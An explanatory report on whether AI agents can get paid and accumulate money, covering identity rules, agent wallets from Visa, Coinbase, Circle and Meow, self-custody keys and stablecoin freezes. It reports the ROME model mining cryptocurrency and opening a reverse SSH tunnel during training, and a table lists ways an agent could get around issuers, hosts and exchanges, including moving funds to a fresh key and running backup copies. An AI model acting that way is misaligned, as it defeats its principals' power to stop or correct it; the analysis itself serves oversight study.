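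Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern regards this as a default that the operating agreement can replace. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day limit isn't among them.

Matthew Scherer disputes this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He doubts that courts would read laws written for companies with members as giving software the powers of a person. The model act offers some support for his doubts because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. Once the last member has left, it is hard to say whose agreement the program is carrying out. Bayern could reply that a company's rules often outlast the people who adopted them. No court appears to have settled the question.

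Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues instead that the plan would largely work, and that a company run by software could then commit crimes with no human in charge for the law to deter. LoPucki also doubts that all states would agree to close this legal gap, because they compete for company registrations.

Even if Bayern is right about company law, the company he describes would still need a bank account. The company would pass the ownership test, since it has no owners to identify, but it would have to name an individual who controls or manages it. A company run entirely by software could not truthfully name one. It could hire a human manager, but the bank would then have a person to contact, and that person might be able to stop the program.

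The founder could also open the account first and withdraw from the company later. The certificate would be accurate because the founder would still be the owner and manager on the day of the application. The bank wouldn't automatically learn of the withdrawal. It must keep customer information up to date in proportion to risk, so it might find out at a periodic review or after an unusual payment, but the rule sets no fixed date for a review. The identity check is therefore much less effective against a company that becomes memberless after opening an account than against one that is already memberless when it applies.

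### Who may operate the account

For an account that Dana already owns, the US identification rules mostly concern Dana's identity. If a relative opens an account for her under a power of attorney, FinCEN treats the relative as "merely an agent" and Dana as the customer. For a company's account, the bank must collect information about the people who can sign for it only when the bank can't verify the company in other ways. A bank can comply without knowing who or what decides each payment, and the rules contain no general ban on letting software make that decision.

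Other constraints do affect the operator. A bank's terms may forbid customers from sharing passwords, and Citi keeps outside agents from logging in to customer accounts. Banks must also watch for suspicious transactions. If an agent moved money through Dana's account in odd patterns, the bank could report or close the account, as it could if a human did the same.

European law deals more directly with who operates the account. The 2015 directive requires a bank to identify any person who claims to act for a customer and to check that they have the authority to do so. It's unclear how this applies to an agent with Dana's login, since software isn't a person. A bank might treat the agent as Dana's tool, in which case it would need to identify only Dana.

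### Was the asymmetry meant as a limit on AI?

The identity rules predate AI agents, so they can't have been aimed at them. According to the sample notice that eCFR provides for banks to show new customers, the purpose is to help the government fight terrorist funding and money laundering. Regulators gave similar reasons for the recent changes. FinCEN justified its February order by citing the cost of repeated checks and their small benefit against financial crime. FDIC (2026), one of the main US bank regulators, welcomed the November proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats.

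The limits that payment companies designed for AI apply to spending. When Google announced AP2 in September 2025, it explained that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy". An agent's purchase therefore raises the questions of whether the user authorised it, whether it reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if it goes wrong. AP2 treats agents as untrusted and OpenAI hides card details from them for a similar reason, to protect the principal's money from the agent. These limits don't explain why the agent has no way to be paid, and the operators don't seem to have presented that as a safety measure.

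Licensing is a more likely explanation. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* (Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues) explains that a US company that receives or controls other people's money in transit may need to register with FinCEN and get a money transmitter licence in every state where it operates. A platform that holds funds, shares wallet keys, or can pause and redirect payments is more likely to need licences, while a tool that only carries out payments its user has authorised is more likely to count as ordinary software. A company that wants to avoid licensing therefore has good reason to pass card payments through and never hold a balance for an agent.

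The same rules could discourage a useful safeguard. A principal would want the power to pause an agent's payments if the agent went wrong, but a platform that keeps this power for itself is more likely to face closer regulation. Klungness and colleagues mention that this can apply even when the control is meant to prevent fraud.

Liability is unsettled as well. US rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against payments they didn't authorise, but Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account authorises everything the agent does. It is also unclear whether the user, the developer, the bank or the merchant should pay for a mistake. A company that let agents sell as well as buy would take on disputes about undelivered work while liability for purchases was still unsettled.

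There may also have been little demand for accounts that let agents receive money. Shops want more buyers and card networks earn fees on purchases, so both benefit when agents can spend. Dana can already take payments through her website, so a separate account for her agent would give her little except more bookkeeping.

This suggests that the spending limits are deliberate, while the lack of a receiving account is mostly a by-product of identity rules. It can still be an effective barrier, but a company that sees a market for receiving accounts for agents can offer them under existing law by putting each one in a verified customer's name. A regulator that relaxes an identity rule to save banks money also has no particular reason to consider what the change would let an AI system do.

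Regulators can tighten the rules for equally unrelated reasons. In June 2026, FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), issued jointly with four other federal agencies, proposed a separate customer identification rule for stablecoin issuers.

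## Which services now let an agent receive, hold and reinvest money?

On 22 November 2026, Visa launched a wallet that lets an AI agent get paid. The agent finds a task online and does it, and the buyer's money goes into a wallet that the agent can then spend from. In March, an agent could only use the same product, Visa CLI, to spend money. Coinbase, Circle and a business-banking company called Meow also offer accounts or wallets that an agent can use to receive and spend money. Visa's is the most useful to follow in detail because the company added receiving within eight months, and what it changed is fairly easy to see.

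### Visa CLI before November

Visa Crypto Labs, Visa's unit for crypto experiments, released a test version of a command-line interface (CLI) for payments on 18 March, according to The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* (2026). A CLI takes typed commands, which an agent can use more easily than a web page made for clicking. The tool let agents pay for online services by card without an API key, the password that software usually needs for each service it calls. The Defiant's *Visa Bets on Agentic Commerce With CLI Payment Tool for AI Agents* describes a closed beta that people could ask to join through GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

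According to Visa's documentation for version 2.3.0, which predates the November wallet, the user bought prepaid credit with a card, and the agent spent it on a catalogue of online tools. An image cost between 1 and 8 cents, a video 10 to 20 cents and a music track about 2 cents. The user could cap daily spending and the price of a single purchase, and Visa enforced the caps on its own servers. None of the listed tools could take a payment from a customer. The closest thing to income was a referral scheme, which gave the user $2 of credit when someone they had invited added a card.

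Visa's rules were looser for spending credit than for buying it. Visa required authentication for every payment, but on Windows and Linux its own server handled this, within tighter limits, without any action from the user. Mac users normally approved payments with a fingerprint or password, though they could turn this off for ordinary payments from remote machines. A user could also approve a session with a cap, such as $5, and let the agent spend up to that amount. Topping up the balance from the card always required a biometric check on the user's own computer.

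An unattended agent could therefore spend its entire balance, but it needed a person to refill it. This strongly limited accumulation because nearly all the credit came from the card.

On the day it released the tool, Visa also described a way to use cards with the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard for payments between programs. Visa wrote that it wanted agents and developers to be able to "pay or be paid" as suited them.

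### What changed in November

The new version gives the owner a wallet on Tempo, a payments blockchain that Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm developed. The wallet holds Open USD (OUSD), a dollar stablecoin that Stripe's subsidiary Bridge issues. CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* explains that the agent earns and spends OUSD through this wallet and that adding the card doesn't charge it. The card is now used to link the agent to a person.

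Faisal (2026), in *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins*, describes how the check works:

1. The owner enters the details of a US Visa card. A separate card vault handles the number and gives Visa a token in its place.
2. The owner completes a one-time-code check with the bank that issued the card.
3. Visa adds the agent's public signing key to its Agent Directory, a register that other businesses can consult.

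After that, the agent signs its requests, and a business can check the signature against the published key. According to The Block's *Visa launches experimental AI agent wallet for eligible US users* (2026), Visa introduced this system, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025 to help shops tell whether an agent had permission to buy for somebody. The wallet extends the protocol to agents that also work.

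The card's bank identified the owner when it issued the card, and Visa relies on that identification without repeating it. Visa's check shows that someone who had the card details and could pass the bank's code check connected this agent to this card. That gives investigators a name to start from if the agent defrauds someone, but a bank would want more before opening an account. According to Faisal, Visa states that its check is not KYC, business verification or sanctions screening, and that it doesn't establish how good the agent's work is. iProUP's *Visa prueba ahora una cartera para verificar agentes de IA* reports that Visa doesn't present the check as a replacement for a marketplace's own controls.

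Cards give Visa a cheap way to link agents to responsible individuals on a large scale. Boursorama's *Visa veut faire travailler votre agent IA contre des stablecoins* reports that the company intends to use its nearly 5 billion payment credentials to do this for each agent, and to open the system to other wallets and marketplaces.

For now, few people can use it. CryptoPotato found in the product's documentation that accounts are by invitation, although Cuy Sheffield, who runs Visa Crypto Labs, presented the launch as open to US users. Prepaid and corporate cards don't qualify, and JPMorgan Chase cards currently don't either. Agents that joined before 18 November are still in a test environment and can't take tasks for verified agents on Tempo's live network.

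Each card can cover up to 25 agents, according to CryptoPotato, but Faisal and Minfin's *Visa запустила гаманець для ШІ-агентів, які можуть заробляти стейблкоїни для своїх хазяїв* (2026) give the limit as 25 per account, which would matter to an owner with two cards. Each agent has its own signing key and spending limit, so 25 agents with limits of $20 a day could together spend $500 a day if the wallet held that much.

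By default, an agent asks its owner before every payment, and it can't raise its own limit. Turnkey, which manages wallet keys, supplies the system that applies the limits and controls signing, so the agent never has unrestricted access to the money. According to Minfin, the owner can also switch on a mode in which an agent on the owner's computer finds tasks, takes them and submits results by itself.

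Faisal writes that only the owner can add funds to the wallet or withdraw them. Wages must be an exception, because they come from a buyer who has accepted the work. In the earlier version, the agent stopped when its credit ran out unless a person bought more. Now its own work can refill the balance, and the main check comes when the agent wants to spend. CryptoPotato describes the approval of each payment as a default, which suggests that an owner can change it. An owner who did so, and also let the agent take tasks by itself, would have a system that could earn and spend within its limits without supervision.

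### A ten-dollar video

Taskmarket, built by the company Daydreams, is the first marketplace to work with the wallet. According to Taskmarket (2026), whoever posts a task puts stablecoins from their wallet in escrow, and the worker's wallet receives them once the poster accepts the result. On the Monday after the launch, Taskmarket listed more than 25 open tasks for verified agents, paying 10 to 50 OUSD each.

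In Sheffield's example, an online shop in Kansas City offers $10 for a 15-second video advertisement, a student in Mumbai takes the job, and their two agents handle everything from finding the task to paying for it. A student with an Indian card couldn't join Visa CLI, but when someone asked about this on social media, Sheffield answered that people outside the United States can reach Taskmarket through a separate service. So workers can apparently earn money on Taskmarket without passing Visa's card check, which is required to use Visa's wallet and to take tasks reserved for verified agents.

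Suppose Dana's agent takes the job instead. The shop's $10 is already locked in escrow, and Visa's software screens the task's requirements before the agent sees them. The agent buys five attempts at the video for 20 cents each, the top price in the earlier version's catalogue, and submits the best one. If the shop picks it, $10 goes into Dana's wallet, leaving her $9 better off. The agent can then ask to spend some of that money on its next job. If it gets permission and does so, it would have received, held and reinvested money.

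Several agents can enter the same task, however, and only the winner gets paid. If *n* equally good agents compete for a reward of *R* and each spends *c* on its entry, each makes on average

*R*/*n* − *c*

per task. With a reward of $10 and costs of $1, five competitors make an average of $1 each, ten break even, and twenty lose 50 cents each. Access to the marketplace is only worth having if the agent's work is better or cheaper than its rivals', and the sums are small so far: BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Nebenjob für die KI* puts Taskmarket's total payout at $5,270.

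Money left in the wallet doesn't automatically earn interest either. The company behind a stablecoin can invest the dollars that back it and collect the interest. Open Standard, which runs OUSD, shares that income with partner businesses, but CryptoPotato notes that holders don't automatically receive any of it. As with a card mandate, the agent's spending limit doesn't rise with its earnings unless Dana raises it.

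She can also stop it by refusing a payment, lowering the limit or withdrawing the balance. Visa could presumably remove the agent from its directory, which would cut it off from verified tasks but wouldn't by itself empty the wallet.

### How a seller gets paid under x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

An agent can also be paid without a marketplace, by selling directly to other programs. It can do this through x402, a protocol Coinbase and Cloudflare are developing together, or the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and Tempo wrote. Both use the HTTP status code 402 "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used since.

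If Dana's agent sold logo files through x402, a sale would go like this:

1. The bakery's agent asks Dana's server for the file.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price, the token it accepts and a blockchain address to pay.
3. The bakery's software signs a transfer of that amount to that address and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. Dana's server checks the signature, or passes it to a company known as a facilitator, which can check it and submit the transfer to the blockchain.
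5. The server delivers the file.

The seller needs a server and an address to be paid. The protocol requires no legal name, business number or country, so the bakery's agent can pay an address without knowing who holds its key. A facilitator can set its own conditions, such as refusing addresses on a sanctions list, but a seller can choose another facilitator or submit the transfers itself. Taskmarket also uses x402 for payments.

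MPP supports several means of payment, including stablecoins and cards. For services that charge by use, Tempo describes sessions in which the buyer's wallet deposits money in a reserve contract (a program on the blockchain) and then pays for each request with a signed voucher. In payment channels of this type, each voucher is usually for the running total, so the seller only has to cash the last one. If a buyer reserves $5 and makes 40 requests at 2 cents each, the seller collects 80 cents and the buyer gets back the other $4.20.

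Whether an MPP seller has to identify itself depends on how the buyer pays. With a stablecoin on Tempo, the seller needs only a wallet address. Tempo's directory of services that accept MPP lists the web addresses, prices and request formats that a buyer's software needs to make a purchase. With a card, the money passes through an acquirer, which will want to identify the seller for the same reasons as with any other merchant. Protocols designed specifically for software therefore keep the same difference between receiving by card and receiving by stablecoin as AP2 does.

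Buying and selling are almost the same operation on a blockchain. Unlike a card token, an agent's wallet has an address, and anyone who knows the address can send funds to it. A developer who gives an agent a stablecoin wallet to pay for data has therefore also given it a way to receive money, perhaps without thinking about it.

### Wallets from Circle and Coinbase

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, describes its Agent Wallets as able to "hold, spend, trade, and earn". According to Circle's *Wallet operations*, an agent can use typed commands to make transfers and payments and to bridge tokens, or move them from one blockchain to another. The agent can also pay services that accept x402.

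In crypto, "earn" can mean getting paid for work or getting a return on tokens that the holder lends out or deposits somewhere. An agent could accumulate money either way, but a return requires capital to begin with. At a 5 percent return, an agent with $100 would make $5 in a year, which is half the price of the Kansas City video. Payment for work therefore matters far more to an agent that starts with little.

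Users log in to a Circle wallet with a one-time code that Circle emails them, according to Circle's *CLI command reference*. An email address doesn't identify anyone by itself, and many people already let agents read their mail, so this login ties an agent to a person less securely than Visa's card check does. Circle may make other checks when a customer exchanges USDC for dollars. It can also freeze USDC in these wallets.

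Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, released its Agentic Wallets in February 2026. An agent can make payments within limits that the user can set for each session and each transaction. Coinbase keeps the signing keys in its own secure hardware, so the agent can request a payment but never has access to the key. Coinbase also screens transfers for high-risk addresses. The wallet works with x402, so an agent can use it to pay for services and can list the wallet's address to receive payment for a service of its own.

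According to The Defiant, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, has argued that agents can own crypto wallets but can't open bank accounts. But in Coinbase's product, the agent operates a wallet that a customer owns.

### Meow's bank accounts and Catena's application

In April 2026, Meow, which offers business accounts through partner banks, began letting AI agents open and run them. That made the other half of Armstrong's claim harder to defend. The accounts hold dollars, so an agent doesn't need to find sellers who accept crypto.

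An agent can fill in the application for such an account on a company's behalf, but it can't be any of the people the application must identify, and a human still has to supply the required information. Most of this information is required by US identification rules: the company's details, including its tax number, proof that it exists, and the identities of its main owners and of a person who runs it, with an individual to certify them. Getting the tax number also requires a person, because the Internal Revenue Service requires a company that applies for one to name an individual as its "responsible party".

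Suppose Dana forms a company and gives her agent a Meow account in the company's name. The bakery's $50 arrives in dollars, and the agent can pay the font shop from the same balance. An agent with the password to Dana's old bank account could have done this too, until the bank noticed and locked it out. Meow's partner banks know that software may be operating the account, so the agent doesn't have to pretend to be Dana and won't be locked out for being software. The agent is probably also easier to supervise, because a bank that expects software can watch for the mistakes software makes.

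Catena, a start-up whose co-founder Sean Neville also co-founded Circle, applied on 18 May 2026 to set up its own trust bank. A trust bank holds and manages assets for customers and usually doesn't lend or take insured deposits. Catena will get banking powers only if regulators approve the application and the bank meets their conditions for opening.

A charter would help with the licensing problem that pushes payment companies towards spend-only designs, because states generally exempt banks from money transmitter licences. Catena could then hold balances for agents and pause their payments without a licence in each state. It would still have to identify its customers as other banks do. The charter would change which company performs the identity check, but it would not help software pass the check.

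### Which limits remain

The table compares the earlier version of Visa CLI with the services that can receive money. The Catena entries describe what its trust bank could offer if it opens.

| Service | Receive | Hold | Reinvest | Account holder | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa CLI, before November | No | Prepaid credit only | No: the agent only spends the user's credit | The user | The user and Visa |
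| Visa CLI, from November | Yes, in OUSD | Yes, in the owner's wallet | Yes, with the owner's approval by default | The cardholder | The owner; Visa for verified tasks |
| Circle Agent Wallets | Yes | Yes | Yes, with sellers who take stablecoins | The person or company that set up the wallet | Whoever controls the login; Circle for USDC |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the user's limits | The customer | The customer and Coinbase |
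| Meow | Yes, in dollars | Yes | Yes, from the company's balance | The company | The company's managers, Meow and its partner bank |
| Catena's proposed trust bank | If approved | If approved | If the customer allows it | The verified customer | The customer and the bank |

An agent with any of the four working services can receive money. The card and checkout programs still don't allow this, and the programs that ordinary shoppers are likely to use are still mostly spend-only. But an agent can now get a service that receives money even if most programs don't. Visa, for example, sells both designs, and a cardholder with an invitation can have a token that only pays and a wallet that also receives money.

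None of these services gives the agent legal title to the money. The wages from Taskmarket belong to the cardholder, and the dollars at Meow belong to the company. All four services use either crypto or someone else's account, so the inference that an AI system must use one or the other still holds literally. But it is much weaker now, because it made those channels sound like ways around the financial system, and in 2026 a card network and a banking company began offering them to customers as products.

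Agents also lack control that their principals can't withdraw, most clearly at Visa and Meow. At Visa, the agent's owner approves payments by default and can take the money out. At Meow, the company's managers can remove the agent's access, and if they don't, the bank can freeze the account. Coinbase can decline to sign a transfer because the keys are on its hardware.

With Circle's wallets, the principal's control depends on who can open the mailbox that receives the login codes. If the codes go to Dana's mailbox, she can get into the wallet whenever she likes. If they go to a separate mailbox she set up for the agent and she has forgotten the password, the agent may be the only one able to log in, and stopping it would then depend on Circle noticing a reason to act.

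## Can an agent hold money in a crypto wallet with no verified person behind it?

The wallets that Visa, Coinbase and Circle offer to agents all let a company refuse a payment or freeze the balance. But an agent can get a wallet without a company, because software can create one without telling anyone who will own it.

### Making a wallet from a random number

On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for stablecoins, making a wallet takes three steps:

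1. The software picks a random whole number *k* between 1 and roughly 10⁷⁷. This is the secret key.
2. It computes a public key *K* = *kG*. Here *G* is a fixed point on a curve that all Ethereum software uses, and *kG* means adding that point to itself *k* times under the curve's own rules. Getting *K* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to get *k* from *K*.
3. It hashes *K* and keeps the last 160 bits of the result as the address.

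An agent that can run code can create a wallet offline, and a thousand more for free. The blockchain has no record of an address until somebody uses it.

Suppose Dana's agent puts such an address on the bakery's invoice, and the baker sends 50 USDC. He probably bought the tokens from an exchange that had checked his identity, so only his end of the payment has a verified person behind it. When the agent spends the money, the computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, but not who or what signed.

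Fees are a small practical obstacle. Ethereum charges transfer fees in its own coin, ether, so a new wallet with 50 USDC and no ether normally can't send anything. Someone else, such as an x402 facilitator, can submit the agent's signed transfer and pay the fee.

No wallet company can decline a payment from a self-hosted wallet, as it could with a hosted one, and ready-made tools for setting one up are easy to find. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* lists several, including Coinbase's AgentKit, and notes that agents might also write their own with popular programming libraries. Withdrawing the ready-made tools would therefore do little to stop a capable agent.

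### Who has the key?

The term "self-custody" doesn't tell you whether Dana has the key or her agent does.

The key to an agent's wallet is usually in a file or in the memory of the computer that runs the agent's software, not in the language model itself. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key, unless the computer uses the kind of sealed hardware described earlier. If the software puts the key into the model's prompt, the company that runs the model receives it too.

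If Dana keeps a copy of the key, both she and the agent can spend the money. She can stop the agent from spending it by emptying the wallet, but only until the agent generates a new key and sends the balance to the new address. Her copy can't move money from that address.

Dana could prevent this by putting the money in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that follows fixed rules. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on how often an agent can pay, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. If the contract lets the agent pay only three approved sellers, the agent can't send the balance to itself. Dana keeps control without relying on a wallet company, but she has to set this up before the agent gets access to the money.

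### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

A stablecoin is a program that keeps a list of balances, and the issuer can give itself special powers over that list. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, Tether can blacklist an address, remove it from the blacklist, or destroy any of its USDT tokens held at a blacklisted address, all without the secret key. The owner of a blacklisted address can still sign a USDT transfer, but the token's program rejects it. The owner can still move any ether held at the same address.

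A frozen address can also keep receiving USDT. CoinTurk's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* reports that BitOK, a blockchain analysis firm, found that 463 wallets had received $65.7 million after Tether blacklisted them. Tether later destroyed those tokens. An agent that checked only for incoming payments could keep delivering logos for money it could never spend.

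The biggest recent use of these powers followed a theft of about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the thieves took most of it in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, bringing the total frozen to about 28 percent of the stolen funds. The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reports that Tether later put the amount it had frozen at nearly $1.57 billion. Two days after the theft, the thieves still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

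Freezes are common, though the counts cover different periods and blockchains. BlockSec counts $1.26 billion of USDT frozen on Ethereum and Tron in 2025. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports 4,858 frozen addresses and over $2.24 billion frozen in a more recent twelve-month period. Tether claims to have frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total, including the Binance money, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*.

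EMM Legal's figures work out to about $460,000 per address, far more than an agent selling logos is likely to have. The usual reasons for a freeze also wouldn't apply to such an agent. BlockSec finds that most freezes follow a law enforcement request, and Tether also acts on the US sanctions list. An agent that did honest work and paid for its server would probably never come to an issuer's attention, even with no verified person behind it.

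If its tokens were frozen, an agent with no legal owner would be worse off than a human because it couldn't claim them as its own. EMM Legal reports that only 3.6 percent of blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the rightful owner, but CoinTurk explains that the owner must first prove the money is theirs, which may take years of police investigations and court orders.

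### What the GENIUS Act adds

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to be technically able to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens, or block a transfer, and to do so when they receive a lawful order. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It also requires issuers to back every token one for one with cash or other safe assets, run programs against money laundering and sanctions violations, and identify their account holders. FinCEN's June proposal would set out how issuers must identify account holders.

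An issuer's account holders are the people and firms that have an account with the issuer itself, for instance to buy or redeem tokens. Most stablecoin users get their tokens from someone else. If the baker buys USDC on an exchange and pays Dana's agent with it, neither the baker nor the agent has an account with Circle, so Circle doesn't have to find out who owns the agent's $50, though it must be able to freeze it.

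An agent that expected a freeze could first swap its stablecoins for ether on a decentralised exchange, a set of smart contracts that lets users trade tokens without opening an account. The value of its balance would then change with the price of ether, which fell more than 3 percent in Asian trading after the Binance theft, according to CNA's *Binance freezes assets after US$6.3 billion heist, crypto industry's biggest*. The agent would also usually have to swap back before each purchase, because sellers on protocols such as x402 mostly take stablecoins.

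### Turning tokens into bank money

To turn USDC into dollars in a bank account, an agent would normally go through an exchange, which has to identify its customers. Allen and colleagues trace this arrangement in the United States to guidance FinCEN issued in 2013, which treats companies that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. As a result, regulation mostly applies where money passes between crypto and the banks. An agent that receives tokens and spends them as tokens never reaches that point. It could also ask somebody else to convert the money, but it would then depend on that person's account.

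An agent that sold financial services to others would raise a different problem. If it set up a mixer (a service that hides where coins came from) and ran it without direction, it's unclear whom a prosecutor could charge. In 2019 FinCEN classed mixers as money transmitters, and US prosecutors used this in their case against Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash. Allen and colleagues explain that the argument depends on who ran the service rather than who first wrote the code.

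### What the money can buy

An agent's largest expense is likely to be computing, and it can buy some of that with crypto, so it may not need to move all its money off the blockchain. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs told CNA that the Binance thieves would have to move the funds "off the blockchain" to use them. That is a reasonable view of North Korea, which TRM Labs blames for the theft and which wants to buy weapons.

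Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to language models for crypto, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, and mention a growing number of cloud services that do the same. An agent can also buy data and online tools through x402 or the Machine Payments Protocol, and post tasks for other agents on Taskmarket. Some shops sell gift cards for crypto, which lets an agent buy from many ordinary retailers.

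For a small agent this may be enough. According to Qu and colleagues, the AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, the bakery's $50 pays for about two days of continuous work. A month costs about $730, plus a few dollars for a basic server.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the computing market accepts crypto. The largest cloud companies mostly bill cards and bank accounts, so an agent paying in crypto for thousands of the newest processors would probably run out of sellers quickly. It would also depend on intermediaries, such as companies that resell access to commercial models. A reseller needs an account with the model's developer, and the developer can tell it to cut off a customer.

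The table follows the money through the wallet and lists who could interfere at each point.

| What the agent does | Who can interfere | How | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds stablecoins | The issuer | Freezes or destroys the tokens | Swap them for ether or bitcoin before a freeze |
| Sends a payment | A wallet company or facilitator | Screens the address and refuses | Submit the transfer directly |
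| Converts to bank money | The exchange | Asks for identification | Spend the tokens as they are |
| Buys use of a model | The reseller or the model's developer | Closes the account | Run a freely downloadable model on a rented server |
| Rents a server | The hosting company | Shuts the server down | Keep a copy running with another host |

Hosting is the hardest of these to do without. Qu and colleagues call it the choke point for an agent that pays its own way, because shutting down the server can disable the agent however much money it has. A backup copy elsewhere helps only if the agent can set it up and pay for it before the first server goes down.

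### Truth Terminal's gift and Automaton's allowance

Two well-known projects have claimed to give an AI its own money. In both, a person supplied or could supply the money, and it is less clear than the publicity suggests that the AI controlled it.

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey built and connected to an account on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) acknowledge in *Truth Terminal* that an anonymous developer created a token called GOAT that October, although many people credited the bot with making it. The bot promoted GOAT, traders bought it, and its valuation reached $300 million. That figure is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it doesn't measure what the bot earned. The money that can be traced to the bot's own posts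 is Andreessen's gift of bitcoin.

Ayrey filtered the bot's posts before they appeared, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. He said the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. He also appears to have controlled the wallet. Truth Terminal therefore shows that an AI persona can attract money, but it provides little evidence about whether software can manage money alone.

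Conway Research's *Automaton*, a program anyone can download, comes much closer to the full loop. When it first starts, it generates an Ethereum wallet and uses a signature from that wallet to access Conway Cloud. There it can pay in stablecoins for servers, web domains and AI models from several leading companies, without a human account. As its balance falls, it switches to cheaper models and does less, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton can put money in a new wallet, rent another server and start a copy of itself there.

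The key is first stored on a machine the creator chooses. If that is the creator's own computer, the creator can presumably copy the key, and if it's a server at Conway Cloud, the company that runs the server might be able to. The creator also has the right to inspect every change the program makes to itself.

The project's description says an automaton can survive only by doing honest work that others pay for. But it also gives the creator a command for adding funds, with $5 as the example, so an automaton could run for months on its creator's money. Bankless points out that the wallets, the x402 payments and the program's regular self-checks all existed already, and that Conway's contribution was to connect them. The payment side seems to work, but earning is unproven, because the description has no income figures to show whether any automaton has covered its costs.

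Each copy gets its own wallet, which is the hardest arrangement for anyone to interfere with. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer wallets that they share with the agent, or that pay them part of the surplus, because they profit from those arrangements. A developer who shares the wallet can also withdraw the funds. For now, developers' desire to profit from agents may do more than any safety rule to keep people in control of them.

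### What ROME did during training

In Automaton, a person deliberately gives software a wallet. The ROME case seems more worrying because nobody asked the agent to do anything with crypto.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a language model for programming and similar tasks built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

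The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with records of the model's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it. The agent had used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer get in past the firewall. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

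Mining matters for accumulation because it brings in money without a customer. Miners do calculations for a blockchain, and the network rewards them with new coins. Most miners join a pool, which credits the coins to whatever address they entered in their software. That address would show who stood to gain from ROME's mining, but the paper's account doesn't include it. The agent might have generated the address, or copied it from an online tutorial, in which case any coins would have gone to a stranger. The paper's account also omits which coin the agent mined, for how long, and whether it obtained any.

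The model's aim is just as uncertain. The paper calls the episodes "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining was a step towards some goal, but the paper doesn't identify one. The model may have been trying to get resources, repeating commands from its training data, or trying things at random in a setting that didn't penalise them. The repetition across runs makes a one-off accident unlikely, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

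Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the agent "went rogue" and started a "side hustle". "Freed itself" has some basis, since the agent acted outside its intended sandbox, but the paper doesn't report that the model copied itself to another computer. "Side hustle" implies an income that nobody has shown. The paper's findings are still serious, because a model in training diverted its owner's computing power towards making money, and the team found out from the firewall rather than from its own monitoring of the training.

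Mining on rented graphics processors usually costs more than the coins are worth, so it makes sense mainly for someone who isn't paying for the processors, as with ROME, which was using Alibaba's. An agent that had to pay for its own processors would need another source of income.

### How unstoppable is an "unstoppable autonomous agent"?

The phrase "unstoppable autonomous agents" comes from Allen and colleagues, who use it for agents that nobody can shut down and that may have crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools. They imagine that somebody could release such an agent on purpose, or that an ordinary agent could escape its sandbox and copy itself.

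The idea takes up only a few paragraphs of a long survey on crypto and AI. The authors didn't build or test such an agent, or name an existing one. They cite Pan and colleagues, whose research found that models could make working copies of themselves on the same machine. They also cite Black and colleagues, who found that models could do many of the separate steps of copying themselves to outside servers but not the whole process, and that identity verification was particularly difficult. The survey concludes that copying to outside infrastructure "remains out of reach".

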